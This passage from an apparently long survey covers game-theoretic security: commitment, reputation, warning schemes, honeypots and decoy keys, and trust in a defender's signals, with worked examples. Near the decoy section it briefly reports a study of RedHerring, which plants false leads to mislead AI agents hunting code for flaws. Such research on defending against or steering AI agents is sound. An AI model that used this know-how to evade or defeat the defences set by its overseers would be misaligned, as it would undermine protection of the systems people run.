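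The fear disappears if the defender's usual action already holds the attacker to the worst payoff the defender can force on it, since the attacker then has nothing to lose by responding to that action. Always inspecting doesn't meet this condition in the audit game, because the attacker gets 1 by refraining and the defender could hold it to 0.5. Noise can also help if it is strong enough that every possible history sometimes occurs by accident, because the attacker then gradually learns how the defender reacts to each one. Noise can therefore make a reputation possible against patient attackers, even though it weakens one against short-lived attackers. Both solutions generally require the defender to be much more patient than the attacker. Wolitzky notes that when both are equally patient, reputation can fail even in a game where they want the same outcome.

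A defender must also survive long enough to benefit from its reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) analyses games in which the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends for good. Reputation can then be useless even to a patient player whose opponents see everything it does. A customs post can tolerate six attacks while it builds a reputation, but a defender cannot if one successful attack could destroy what it protects.

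### Committing to the visible part of a policy

A defender can build a reputation only for behaviour that outsiders can distinguish from the alternatives. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) models this by grouping together the defender's actions that look the same to the attacker. The defender can commit to how often it uses each group, but within a group it will always choose the action with the highest payoff, because the attacker can't see which one it chose.

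One of his examples has four defender actions and two attacker actions. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Action a is always the defender's best, so without commitment the attacker plays B and the defender gets 2. With full commitment, the defender mixes a and b equally, the attacker plays A, and the defender gets 6.5. Suppose instead that a looks the same as b, and c the same as d. Nobody will believe that the defender ever plays b, because a is better for the defender and looks the same. The defender can still use d to make A attractive, but this is believable only if d is at least as good for the defender as c, which requires the attacker to play B at least half the time. The defender does best when it mixes a and d equally and the attacker mixes A and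 B equally, which gives the defender 3.5.

In the audit game, suppose attackers can see the inspector's van arrive but cannot tell whether the inspector checks anything. If a real check costs more than a visit for show, the defender will make only visits for show. Attackers will then ignore the van, and a reputation for sending it will be worthless. The defender could restore the reputation's value by publishing what each inspection found.

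Conitzer proves that such jumps can occur at either extreme. In some games, making just two of many actions look alike removes almost all the value of commitment. In others, letting the attacker tell any two groups of actions apart provides nearly all of it. In randomly generated games, most of the benefit came with the step from one group to two, which is encouraging for defenders who can show only a little of what they do. However, those simulations assumed that a trusted mediator helped the defender.

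As in a correlated equilibrium, the mediator privately tells each side which action to take, but it also publishes afterwards what it told the defender. Attackers can then check, round by round, whether the defender's visible behaviour matched its instructions. In one example, the mediator raises the defender's payoff from 1 to 6⅓. This gain is possible only if the defender does not know what the mediator told the attacker. Otherwise the defender would use that knowledge to choose among actions the attacker cannot tell apart, and the attacker would stop following the advice.

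### Lotteries that outsiders can check

Publishing the draw is useful even if the attacker receives no advice. Suppose a notary draws each day's action in the audit game, tells the defender the result in the morning and publishes it in the evening. If there was no inspection that day, everyone can then tell whether the draw called for one.

A reputation for obeying the notary is easier to build than a reputation for following an unseen lottery. If the notary's lottery calls for an inspection 60% of the time, attackers will attack only if they expect the defender to obey such a call less than five times in six. Each time they attack on a day when the defender obeys a call to inspect, the probability they assign to the defender always obeying is therefore multiplied by at least 1.2. If that probability starts at 1%, the expected number of attacks is at most 42, compared with 229 when attackers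 see only the inspections.

Checking the draw also makes legal enforcement possible. A court cannot punish a defender for skipping an inspection if the draw might not have called for one. Once the draw is on record, a fine of more than 1 for each required inspection the defender skips would remove the temptation to skip in the audit game, provided someone other than the defender decides whether to impose it. An automated system that draws the action and dispatches the inspector goes further, because the defender no longer decides whether to follow the draw. Belief in the policy then depends on who can override the system and whether attackers could detect an override.

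### Committing to how resolve will be shown

Some defenders cannot commit to act when attacked, and would not want to. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such a state should instead commit to how it will communicate. In the paper's model, a defender holds an object that a challenger wants. The defender will later learn its resolve, meaning how much it values the object, which determines whether it would fight or give way. Before the challenger moves, the defender can take a costly action to show its resolve.

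Theorists distinguish sunk costs from audience costs. A defender bears a sunk cost, such as that of a military exercise, whatever happens next. It bears an audience cost only if it backs down after the challenger attacks, as when a leader has publicly staked their reputation on standing firm. James Fearon argued in 1997 that audience costs serve the defender better on average, because the defender doesn't bear them if the threat works.

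In a numerical example from the paper, the object is worth 3 to a defender with high resolve and 0.8 to one with low resolve. The defender would win a war with probability 0.6, and war lowers its payoff by 1.5 and the challenger's by 0.4. Fighting is therefore worth 0.3 to a defender with high resolve and −1.02 to one with low resolve, who would rather give way and get 0. The object's value to the challenger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.5. A challenger who is sure the defender will fight attacks only if that value is above 1, which happens a third of the time.

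If the defender chooses its sunk cost after learning its resolve, a defender with high resolve must spend enough to discourage one with low resolve from imitating it. A successful imitator would deter two thirds of challengers and gain ⅔ × 0.8, or about 0.53, so the sunk cost has to be that large.

A defender who commits to a rule before learning its resolve doesn't need a signal that greatly reduces its payoff. The rule prevents imitation, so the two actions only have to look different, and the defender can use whichever visible action reduces its payoff least. Suppose this action reduces the payoff by 0.1 and the probability of high resolve is 80%. The best rule then reverses the signal's usual meaning by having the defender take the action when its resolve is low and do nothing when its resolve is high. The average loss is 0.02, compared with 0.08 if the defender took the action when its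 resolve was high.

The table gives the results for an 80% chance of high resolve, calculated from the model's formulas.

| How the defender shows its resolve | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost, chosen after it learns its resolve | 1.25 | 27% |
| Sunk cost, under a rule fixed in advance | 1.66 | 27% |
| Audience cost of at most 0.6 | 1.17 | 46% |
| Audience cost of 1.02 or more | 1.72 | 33% |

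A large enough audience cost still leaves the defender best off. It makes backing down so painful that even a defender with low resolve will fight, which deters more challengers but leads to more wars with those who attack anyway. A small audience cost is the worst choice because defenders with low resolve sometimes bluff, and some challengers, knowing this, attack a defender who turns out to be serious. Sawada and colleagues prove that the defender always does better with the rule fixed in advance than with audience costs too small to stop bluffing. They also show that a slightly larger audience cost can make the defender worse off, because bluffers incur it when challengers call their bluff. By their account, there is little evidence that real audience costs are large enough to bind leaders.

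The proposal moves the commitment problem to an earlier stage. A defender who finds that it has low resolve is supposed to give up 0.1 to announce its weakness. If it skipped the announcement, it would keep the 0.1 and deter two thirds of challengers, for a total gain of about 0.63. The rule works only if the defender is bound to make the announcement.

Sawada and colleagues suggest using laws and automated algorithms to bind a government to its policy. They point to the American DEFCON system, which ties levels of military readiness to actions planned in advance. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviet Union would notice any reduction in readiness, but also that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. An adversary can see the responses prepared under such systems, but officials can still depart from them. Sawada and colleagues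 leave open how well their rule would work if a government could sometimes override it. For a law to work, officials would also need a way to establish and record the state's resolve, which is much harder than checking whether an inspector turned up.

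## Warnings and decoys: signals about the defence in one encounter

An attacker who has read the published policy knows how likely each target is to be guarded, but only the defender knows where the guards are today. The defender can keep that knowledge secret or reveal part of it at a useful moment, for example by putting up a sign or switching on a light. A signalling scheme sets how often the defender shows a warning when a target is protected and when it is not. The defender publishes the scheme along with its coverage, so the attacker can work out how likely a target is to be protected when a warning appears.

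### Warning an attacker who has chosen a target

*Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) studies warnings that reach the attacker after it has picked a target. The defender first publishes its coverage and draws the day's deployment. The attacker then picks a target and approaches it without seeing whether it is guarded. The defender shows a warning there or stays silent, as its signalling scheme requires, and the attacker either goes ahead or withdraws. If it withdraws, both sides get a payoff of 0.

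Suppose each target has a guard with probability 0.4. The attacker gains 1 from hitting an unguarded target and loses 1 from hitting a guarded one. The defender loses 1 when the attacker hits an unguarded target and nothing otherwise. Without warnings, the attacker averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from attacking, so it attacks, and the defender loses 0.6 on average.

Now let the defender warn whenever there is a guard, and also on two thirds of the occasions when there is none. The four possible cases have these probabilities:

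| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard** | 0.4 | 0 |
| **No guard** | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Half of the warnings are bluffs. An attacker who sees one has an even chance of meeting a guard, so it expects to gain 0 on average by attacking and is just willing to withdraw. If there is no warning, the target is certainly unguarded and the attacker strikes. The defender's average loss falls to 0.2, while the attacker still gains 0.2 on average.

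The whole improvement comes from the bluffs, as a comparison of schemes shows:

| When there is no guard, the defender warns | Defender's average loss | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60% of the time | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| two thirds of the time | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| always | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Warning only when guards are present helps the attacker avoid them and does nothing for the defender. If the defender always warns, the warning carries no information and the attacker ignores it. Bluffing 60% of the time is a sensible compromise, because an attacker who ignored a warning would then lose about 0.05 on average, and the defender gives up only 0.04 to make heeding the warning better for the attacker than ignoring it.

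The defender must commit to the signalling scheme just as it must commit to the coverage. On a fifth of all occasions, it must stay silent while an attacker approaches a target it knows to be unguarded, although a warning would turn the attacker away. A defender who always gave the warning in these cases would get the result in the last row of the table. As with the signals of resolve that Sawada and colleagues study, a signal that is easy to send works because the sender has committed to a rule for using it. If the attacker ignores every warning, however, the defender is no worse off than without the scheme, losing 0.6 either way.

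### When signals help

Warnings can be very valuable to a defender who is slightly short of guards. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 99 air marshals protect 200 equally important flights. If the attacker strikes an unprotected flight, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 2. If the flight is protected, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 1. With one more marshal, the attacker would have nothing to gain on average from attacking. With only 99, the attacker gains 0.01 on average and the defender loses 0.515. The best warnings reduce the defender's average loss to 0.02.

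The defender groups together encounters that are bad for the defender and worthless on average to the attacker, and persuades the attacker to skip them. The attacker therefore ends up no worse off. Xu and colleagues prove that, at a given coverage, the attacker's average payoff under the best scheme is exactly the same as without signals. They also show that two signals are always enough, because the defender can merge any signals that lead to the same response.

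To state the general condition, let the attacker gain *G* from hitting an unguarded target and lose *P* if it meets a guard. Let the defender lose *L* in the first case and gain *C* in the second. There are two situations in which signals help:

- The attacker would attack without signals, and *L*/*G* is greater than *C*/*P*.
- The attacker would stay away without signals, and *L*/*G* is less than *C*/*P*.

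The first condition holds when a successful attack hurts the defender more than it benefits the attacker, or when an arrest hurts the attacker more than it benefits the defender. Signals never help in a zero-sum game, where *L* equals *G* and *C* equals *P*, because the attacker wants any encounter the defender would like to avoid.

In the second situation, the defender uses silence as a lure. Suppose coverage is 0.6, an arrest is worth 2 to the defender, and *L*, *G* and *P* are all 1. The attacker would average −0.2 by attacking, so it stays away and both sides get 0. The defender can instead announce the guard a third of the time when there is one, and otherwise say nothing. When the defender is silent, there is then an even chance of a guard, so the attacker averages 0 whether it attacks or stays away. If it attacks in that case, the defender averages 0.4 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 per encounter.

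Signals also affect where the guards should go. Take two targets with coverage 0.4 each, where *G* and *P* are 1 at both. At the first target, *L* is 1 and *C* is 0. At the second, *L* and *C* are both 2. Without signals, the defender loses 0.6 from an attack on the first target and 0.4 from an attack on the second, so it covers the second slightly less to draw the attacker there. With signals, the loss at the first target drops to 0.2 and the loss at the second stays at 0.4, so the defender should steer the attacker to the first.

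Xu and colleagues solve for coverage and signals together. For each target, the defender finds the highest coverage at which that target is still the attacker's best choice, then calculates its own payoff at that coverage with the best signals. A second calculation handles the case where no target is worth attacking. The defender then picks the best result. Each step is a linear program, so the problem is about as easy as finding the best coverage alone. In more than 20,000 random games, signals improved the defender's payoff, especially when its payoff without them was negative.

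The method relies on a lemma that the defender's payoff at a target, with the best signals, never falls as coverage rises. The lemma holds for signals that deter, but not for lures. In the lure example, the defender gets 0.5 at coverage of 0.5 without any signals, because the attacker is already indifferent, but only 0.4 at coverage of 0.6 with the best signals. The method still finds the right answer if the defender can leave guards off a target. Such a defender does not need a lure at that target, so silence is useful as bait mainly when the guards have to be there for some other reason.

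### Who sees the warning

These gains depend on the attacker seeing only the signal at its chosen target, and only after choosing it. Suppose two guards protect five targets like those in the first example, and the attacker can read all five signals before it chooses. If the defender draws each signal separately, at least one of the three unguarded targets shows no warning on 70% of days, and the attacker hits it without risk. On the other days every target shows a warning, so the attacker learns nothing and succeeds 60% of the time. The defender loses 0.88 on average, compared with 0.6 if it gave no warnings.

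*Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Xu, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) explains why signals don't improve the best commitment in an ordinary two-player game, using an argument that goes back to Conitzer. The defender could commit directly to the mix that each signal implies, and the same is true of a mediator's instructions. The argument doesn't apply to a warning at a single target, because the warning makes the attacker believe that coverage there is 0.5, and two guards could not provide that coverage at all five targets.

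The defender can also gain by telling different attackers different things. The numerical example of Xu, Freeman and colleagues involves two competing firms, but its payoffs also fit a ticket inspector who can be at only one of two stations. A traveller starts at North station with probability 0.55 and at South station otherwise. A traveller who dodges the fare gains 2 at North or 1 at South if the inspector is away, and loses 1 at either station if the inspector is there. The inspector gets 1 if the traveller buys a ticket.

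To deter travellers, the inspector must be at North two thirds of the time and at South half the time. It cannot do both, so without announcements its best payoff is 0.55, from deterring travellers at North. With announcements, it can spend half its time at each station. At North, a loudspeaker announces an inspection whenever the inspector is there and on half of the other days. A traveller who hears the announcement thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the inspector is there, and buys a ticket. South needs no announcement, because being there half the time is enough. The inspector's payoff rises to 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45, or about 0.86.

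Travellers would disrupt this plan if they could choose which announcement to listen to, because the one at North is informative and South has none. Xu, Freeman and colleagues construct a scheme in which no type of traveller has a reason to switch to another type's announcement, and the inspector still gets about 0.78. The gain disappears if everyone must receive the same announcement.

### When detection is uncertain

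A defender may not know whether there is an attacker to warn. In South African parks, drones with thermal cameras look for poachers at night and can switch on a light to scare them off. The software that scans the video sometimes misses a person, and trees sometimes hide the light from the poacher. *To Signal or Not To Signal* (Bondi, Oh and colleagues, 2020) adds both kinds of error to the model. A drone cannot stop an attack by itself, so an animal's protection depends on a ranger being close enough to respond.

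Suppose a ranger is near the drone two thirds of the time and the drone spots a poacher 60% of the time. A ranger then responds in 0.67 × 0.6 = 40% of cases, the same coverage as in the warning example. A defender who switches on the light only after spotting someone can bluff in just 20% of cases, when the drone sees the poacher but no ranger is near. The light stays off in the 40% of cases where the drone sees nobody, and with the warning example's payoffs the defender loses 0.4. If the defender also switches on the light half the time when the drone sees nobody, its loss falls to 0.2, because the poacher doesn't know whether the drone has spotted them.

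Bondi and colleagues also let rangers respond when the drone reports nobody. A ranger may check a neighbouring location anyway, and the defender plans these visits in advance as part of its policy. Bondi and colleagues prove that in some games, a defender who plans as if the drone never missed anyone gives up at least the miss rate times its worst possible loss. With a miss rate of 0.4 and a worst loss of 10, that is at least 4. Such a defender can do worse than one with no drones. Better detection never hurts a defender who plans correctly, because the defender can always ignore some of the detections.

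A poacher who misses the light behaves as if there had been no warning. In the basic example, if a quarter of warnings go unseen, the poacher sees no light in 40% of cases, and a guard is present in a quarter of those. The poacher still does better by going ahead, and the defender's loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3. This increase is mild; across all games, Bondi and colleagues find no limit to how much a defender can lose by ignoring this kind of error.

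### Decoys

A warning makes an unguarded target look guarded, while a decoy makes a trap look worth attacking. Decoys include honeypots, which are fake computer systems that record what intruders do, and honeytokens, which are fake passwords or access keys that raise an alarm when used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published its first guidance on such decoys in September 2026, as Starks (2026) reports in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*.

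*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how many decoy machines, or honeypots, a network needs. In the model, the attacker knows the share of honeypots but not which machines they are, and sees only whether a machine looks busy or quiet. A real machine's workload determines how busy it looks, while the defender chooses how busy each honeypot looks.

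In a numerical example, real machines are busy half the time. A successful attack on a real machine transfers 4 from the defender to the attacker if the machine is busy and 2 if it is quiet. An attack on a honeypot transfers 2 from the attacker to the defender if the honeypot looks busy and 1 if it looks quiet. Each attack also costs the attacker 1. A honeypot costs the defender 0.5 to maintain, plus 0.2 to look busy.

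| Honeypots per 100 real machines | Attacks on busy machines | Attacks on quiet machines | Defender's best payoff per real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | −3.00 |
| Fewer than 50 | 100% | 100% | −2.35 |
| 50 to 75 | 60% | 100% | −1.83 |
| More than 75 | 10% | 0% | −0.58 |

With 75 honeypots, 50 look busy and 25 look quiet. An attacker who chooses a busy-looking machine has an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 3, after the cost of the attack. One who chooses a quiet-looking machine gains 1 two times in three and loses 2 one time in three. Attacking either group is worth nothing on average, so the defender should have slightly more than 75 honeypots to deter attacks. Any beyond that only add maintenance costs. With 74 honeypots, the defender gets about 1.25 less per real machine than with 76.

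Some attacks remain because this is an equilibrium without commitment. If nobody attacked the honeypots, the defender would let them look quiet to save the 0.2, so the attacker has to attack busy machines 10% of the time to keep the pretence worthwhile. A defender who committed 76 honeypots to looking busy 67% of the time would make every attack unprofitable and get about −0.48. Xu, Chen and colleagues do not consider this option, but they show that the best equilibrium is a plausible prediction, because two sides who respond to each other's past frequencies will reach it if the number of honeypots is close to the threshold but not exactly on it.

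### Attackers who test for decoys

In practice, intruders can inspect an object before they use it, and *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) identifies a conflict this creates for the defender. A defender who values catching intruders adds decoys until intruders are only just willing to use an object. But intruders who are only just willing to act have the most to gain from finding out whether the object is real. Gans proves this for every informative private test, including inaccurate ones.

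In an example with illustrative numbers, half of a company's access keys are decoys. An intruder gains 1 from using a real key and loses 1 from using a decoy. The defender loses 1 in the first case and gains 3 in the second. The intruder can pay for a test that always tells real keys from decoys and raises no alarm.

If all the keys look alike, an intruder that doesn't test them averages 0. One that tests uses only the real keys and averages 0.5 − c, where c is the payoff it gives up to test. If c is 0.5 or more, the intruder gains nothing by testing and the usual persuasion result still holds. If c is lower, the defender has to sort the keys into groups that look different to the intruder, for example by storing them in different places. The intruder will use a group's keys without testing if the share of decoys is at most c, and will leave the group alone if the share of real keys is at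 most c.

If sorting the keys costs nothing and ties go the defender's way, the best arrangements are these, with all figures per key that an intruder finds:

| Price of a test | Best arrangement | Decoys used | Real keys used | Defender's payoff | Intruder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | One group, half decoys | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Five sixths of keys in a group with 40% decoys, the rest all decoys | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
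| 0.1 | Half of keys in a group with 10% decoys, half in a group with 90% | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.40 |

At the middle price, nobody tests, but the possibility of testing still moves payoff from the defender to the intruder. Below a price of 0.25, a group with few enough decoys to be usable loses the defender more than it gains. The defender then uses the decoys for the opposite purpose, packing them around some of the real keys so that intruders leave those keys alone. Gans finds the same three ranges in general, and their boundaries depend on the existing share of decoys and the cost of rearranging them.

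The first two rows show that when the price of a test falls from 0.5 to 0.4, intruders set off a third fewer decoys but use just as many real keys. Gans concludes that a fall in alerts does not reliably show that a system has become safer.

Related work on persuasion also finds that the sender is weaker when checking is easy. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* cites a 2023 result of this kind by Matysková and Montes, in which the sender designs its signal to discourage the receiver from checking. How the sender should adjust is less settled. In the example above, sorting the keys gives intruders more information than leaving them in a single group. By contrast, *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) finds that when a sender addresses a varied public, the sender's best signal becomes less informative as checking gets easier.

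Which range applies in practice depends on the decoy. Gans cites a 2018 study that identified 7,605 decoy systems across the internet, so some honeypots are evidently easy to recognise. Decoys inside program code may be harder to dismiss. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested RedHerring, a defence that plants false leads for AI agents searching code for security flaws. One agent, told that the code might contain decoys, still spent about 30% of its output on them and confirmed 37.2% fewer real flaws than an agent given the same notice but no decoys. The notice alone also reduced how many flaws the agent found in code without decoys, because an agent that suspects a trap passes over some real flaws too.

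## Trust in the defender's signals over repeated encounters

A warning is useful only if attackers act on it, and attackers who meet the same defender many times can judge its warnings from experience. Researchers usually call this judgement trust, but they use the word to mean several different things.

In models of reputation, trust is the attacker's belief about the defender's type, such as the probability that the defender never bluffs. Other models use a running score, which rises after accurate signals and falls after false ones. Experimenters mostly measure compliance, the share of warnings after which the attacker withdraws. Discovering a bluff can affect these measures very differently. The probability that the defender never bluffs drops to zero, but a score that gives the past a weight of 90% might fall only from 0.9 to 0.81, and compliance might not change at all.

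Some researchers use the word "trust" without reference to a record of past encounters. Deori and Kulkarni (2024), in *Informativeness and Trust in Bayesian Persuasion*, treat trust as a limit on the signal, which must contain more truth than untruth if anyone is to act on it. Pawlick, Chen and Zhu (2018), in *iSTRICT*, consider devices such as self-driving cars that take data from online services. A device may deal with a service only once, so it has to decide whether to believe the service based on the incentives of whoever might control it. An attacker who meets the defender only once is in the same position. Over repeated encounters the attacker also has a record of the earlier ones, and trust here means the attacker's readiness to act on the defender's signals, based on that record.

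### What trust is worth

In the warning example, guards cover 40% of targets, and the defender warns at all of these and at two thirds of the rest, so half of its warnings are bluffs. Suppose a warned attacker goes ahead with probability *x*. In 20% of encounters the target is unguarded and the defender is silent, so the attacker strikes and the defender loses 1. In another 40% the defender is bluffing, and it loses 1 whenever the attacker ignores the bluff. Its average loss is therefore

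0.2 + 0.4*x*.

If the defender publishes its coverage but sends no warnings, its loss is 0.6. Warnings therefore add 0.4(1 − *x*) to the defender's payoff from committing to coverage alone. This gain is 0.4 if every attacker complies, 0.2 if half do and zero if none do.

At this bluff rate, a warned attacker is indifferent between attacking and complying, so the usual prediction that *x* is zero assumes that indifferent attackers do what the defender prefers. If the defender bluffs slightly less often, attackers have only a weak reason to comply, and they can see it only if they know the bluff rate.

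### When a record can replace commitment

A defender who has not committed to its signalling scheme will want to warn at every unguarded target, because it loses 1 if it stays silent there. It might hold back to protect its future credibility. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) examines this possibility for a sender who faces a succession of receivers, each present for one round. A patient sender can match the average payoff of a committed one only if receivers can check past messages perfectly and the best scheme always sends the same message in the same situation. The best warning scheme fails the second condition because it warns at an unguarded target only some of the time.

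In the warning example, this failure removes the whole benefit of signals. Suppose everyone learns after each encounter whether there was a guard. At an unguarded target, a warning that works leaves the defender 1 better off than silence. The defender will sometimes choose silence only if each bluff lowers its later payoffs by 1, for instance because attackers ignore its warnings for a while afterwards. Bluffs occur in 40% of encounters, so these later losses average 0.4 per encounter. The defender also loses 0.2 through silence, so its total loss is 0.6, the same as with no warnings.

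A less detailed record works better. The published version of *Persuasion for the long run* (2024) shows that a sender can get the full benefit of persuasion without such punishments if the record contains only coarse summary statistics, as in many online rating systems. Suppose an auditor reviews the defender's last 1,000 encounters at unguarded targets and publishes only whether the defender stayed silent in at least a third of them. The defender has a fixed number of bluffs, and using one today leaves one fewer for later, so a patient defender has no reason to bunch them. Attackers cannot see how many bluffs remain, so they treat every warning alike. The defender passes each review, so nobody has to punish it.

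Attackers may see the defender's warnings but never learn whether there was a guard. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a long-lived player in this position, whose opponents see its past actions but not the private information behind them. The player can build a reputation for how often it takes each action, but not necessarily for when. Luo and Wolitzky show that it can still secure its Stackelberg value if, among other conditions, its best scheme is the only optimal way for it to match those actions to its private information.

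The warning example does not meet this condition. The defender's scheme produces warnings in 80% of encounters, but the defender could warn just as often by warning at every unguarded target and at half of the guarded ones. If attackers kept responding as before, they would then attack only guarded targets and the defender would lose nothing. Attackers cannot detect this switch by counting warnings, so the count alone gives them no reason to trust the defender. They also need some information about where the guards were.

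Another possible record shows only whether a player has kept its past promises. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) cites 2022 work by Fudenberg, Gao and Pei in which a patient player announces its intended action and its opponents see only this record. A notary could provide such a record by drawing the defender's signals, as with the inspections in the audit game.

### Learning a scheme from experience

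A defender that has bound itself to a scheme can still lose if attackers have to work the scheme out for themselves. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, assume that after each round the receiver learns the true situation and updates its estimate of what each signal means. With the sender's payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the sender's loss from this learning in round *k* is at most the sum over all signals of

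√(*p*/*k*) × ν/*d*.

As in the bound of Karabag and colleagues, ν measures randomness and *d* is the distance to the point where the response changes. Here ν measures the randomness of the situation once the signal is known. The new factor *p* is how often the sender uses the signal. Under the best warning scheme, half of the warnings are genuine and the attacker is indifferent, so *d* is zero and the formula gives no useful limit.

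The next table shows the effect in the warning example. The attacker ignores the next warning if fewer than half of the past warnings were genuine, and tosses a coin if exactly half were. Each cell gives the defender's average loss.

| Share of unguarded targets with a warning | Attacker knows the scheme | After 10 warnings | After 100 warnings | After 1,000 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
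| 60% | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

A defender who bluffs as often as theory allows loses half the value of its warnings, no matter how long attackers watch. Bluffing at half of the unguarded targets works much better against attackers who have seen about 100 warnings. Attackers who have seen only ten warnings make so many mistakes that the bluff rate hardly matters.

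Signals are harder to learn than coverage, because a receiver learns what a signal means only when the sender uses it. Probine and colleagues construct a family of games with *n* possible situations in which the number of rounds the sender needs to come within 1/*n* of its full value grows at least as fast as *n*⁴. In a matching game without signals, a number of rounds proportional to *n*³ log *n* is enough.

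A sender can therefore gain by using fewer signals with clearer meanings. Probine and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a planner alerts visitors to incidents in a city with 40 locations and 20 possible incidents. The best scheme for visitors who already know the signalling scheme got its value from four signals. The scheme designed for visitors with 100 rounds of experience relied on two and made the visitors' best choice stand out more from the next best.

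### Trust as a running score

Attackers may not keep a full count. In Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman (2025), in *The Trust-Building Game*, trust is a number between 0 and 1 that changes after each round according to

new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × *s*,

where *s* is 1 if the other player did something trustworthy and 0 if it did not. The weight λ measures how long the memory is. A player acts on its trust only when the score reaches a threshold. If trust starts at 0 and the threshold is 0.5, a player with λ = 0.6 needs two good rounds before it trusts, and one with λ = 0.9 needs seven.

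A score gives older warnings less and less weight, so unlike a full count, it never settles. If each warning updates the score, the score fluctuates about as much as an average of the last (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) warnings, which is 19 for λ = 0.9 and 99 for λ = 0.98. An attacker with λ = 0.98 therefore behaves roughly like one in the 100-warning column of the table, even after a million rounds. Against such attackers, a defender always has to bluff less than the theoretical maximum.

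A score also gives the defender a reason to consider cycles. It could be honest until attackers trust it, bluff heavily until they stop, and then start again. Arcaklioglu and Eksin studied this strategy for a seller of refurbished phones who may describe bad phones as good. Each buyer appears once and sees the seller's public score. The score rises when the seller admits that a phone is bad and falls when a lie comes to light. It does not move when a lie goes undetected. If the seller lies about a share *u* of its bad phones and a share γ of these lies comes to light, the score settles at

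(1 − *u*) / (1 − *u* + γ*u*).

A seller that is honest only half the time and gets caught in 30% of its lies ends up with a score of about 0.77.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin proved that when the score adjusts slowly, no policy earns more in the long run than holding the score at its best level. The seller builds up its credibility, which the score measures, through honesty and runs it down by lying. Over a full cycle the score returns to where it began, so the seller's gain from lowering it only offsets what the seller gave up to raise it. The seller's average payoff over the cycle is therefore an average of the payoffs at all the levels the score passed through, which cannot be higher than the payoff at the best of them. Running the score down once brings a limited gain, which matters less the longer the game lasts.

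They also found that managing the score benefits the seller only because buyers take it at face value. In their main example, 30% of phones are good and 30% of lies are detected. A seller using the best policy sells a phone in 42% of rounds, compared with 30% for one who always lies or never lies. If buyers knew the detection rate and corrected for the undetected lies, this advantage would disappear.

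The result on cycles assumes that the seller cares only about its long-run average and can switch between honesty and lying at no cost, and that conditions stay the same over time. In simulations with seasonal demand, cycles raised sales by 5.4% when a season lasted 200 rounds and demand swung by half, but by only 1.3% when the season lasted 400. When each switch had a fixed cost, a seller who had to be either fully honest or fully dishonest did better with longer phases of each. Arcaklioglu and Eksin cite a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which fully rational buyers with limited records do produce cycles.

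The argument applies to a defender in the warning example, because its payoff in each encounter also changes in proportion to how often it bluffs. A customs service with steady traffic would then gain nothing from alternating between honest and dishonest months. A service that faces a peak in smuggling every summer might gain by bluffing less in spring, if attackers' trust adjusts within a season.

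### People who face repeated warnings

The most direct evidence on compliance comes from an online game in *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone* (Cooney, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk played an employee trying to steal data from company computers. After instructions, a quiz and five practice trials, they played four rounds of 25 trials. Each round had six computers with different rewards, penalties and coverage. In each trial, a participant picked a computer, sometimes saw a warning with the probability that it was false, and then attacked or withdrew.

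Cooney and colleagues modelled compliance using 17,786 choices that participants made after a warning, in experiments with three signalling schemes. Participants attacked often at first, apparently to explore, and became more compliant with experience. Judging from the models' accuracy figures, they attacked after about 73% of warnings in the second round, 69% in the third and 64% in the fourth. If attackers in the warning example behaved like this, warnings would be worth about 0.11 at first and 0.14 later, instead of 0.4. Under most of the schemes, as in the warning example, a warned attacker gained zero on average by attacking, so participants lost little by ignoring a warning. Without a warning, they attacked more than 96% of the time.

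Cooney and colleagues compared six ways to use warnings. Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues designed one of these, the "full scheme", for perfectly rational attackers.

| Scheme | How it differs from the full scheme | Result for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | Coverage only | Worse than the full scheme |
| Full scheme | – | Better than no warnings in total |
| Adjusted bluff rate | A model chose the bluff rate, which led to more warnings | Worse than the full scheme |
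| Three-quarters scheme | A quarter fewer warnings at every computer, with the same share of bluffs | Better in total, but worse in the fourth round |
| Decision tree | A model of compliance chose how often to warn at each computer | Better in total, with no clear difference in the third round |
| Neural network | The same, with a more detailed model | Better in every round |

The success of the three-quarters scheme is surprising, because it is worse than the full scheme against a perfectly rational attacker. Suppose the defender in the warning example shows only a fraction *f* of its usual warnings, leaving out genuine warnings and bluffs in equal proportion. Its average loss is then

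0.6 − 0.4*f*(1 − *x*).

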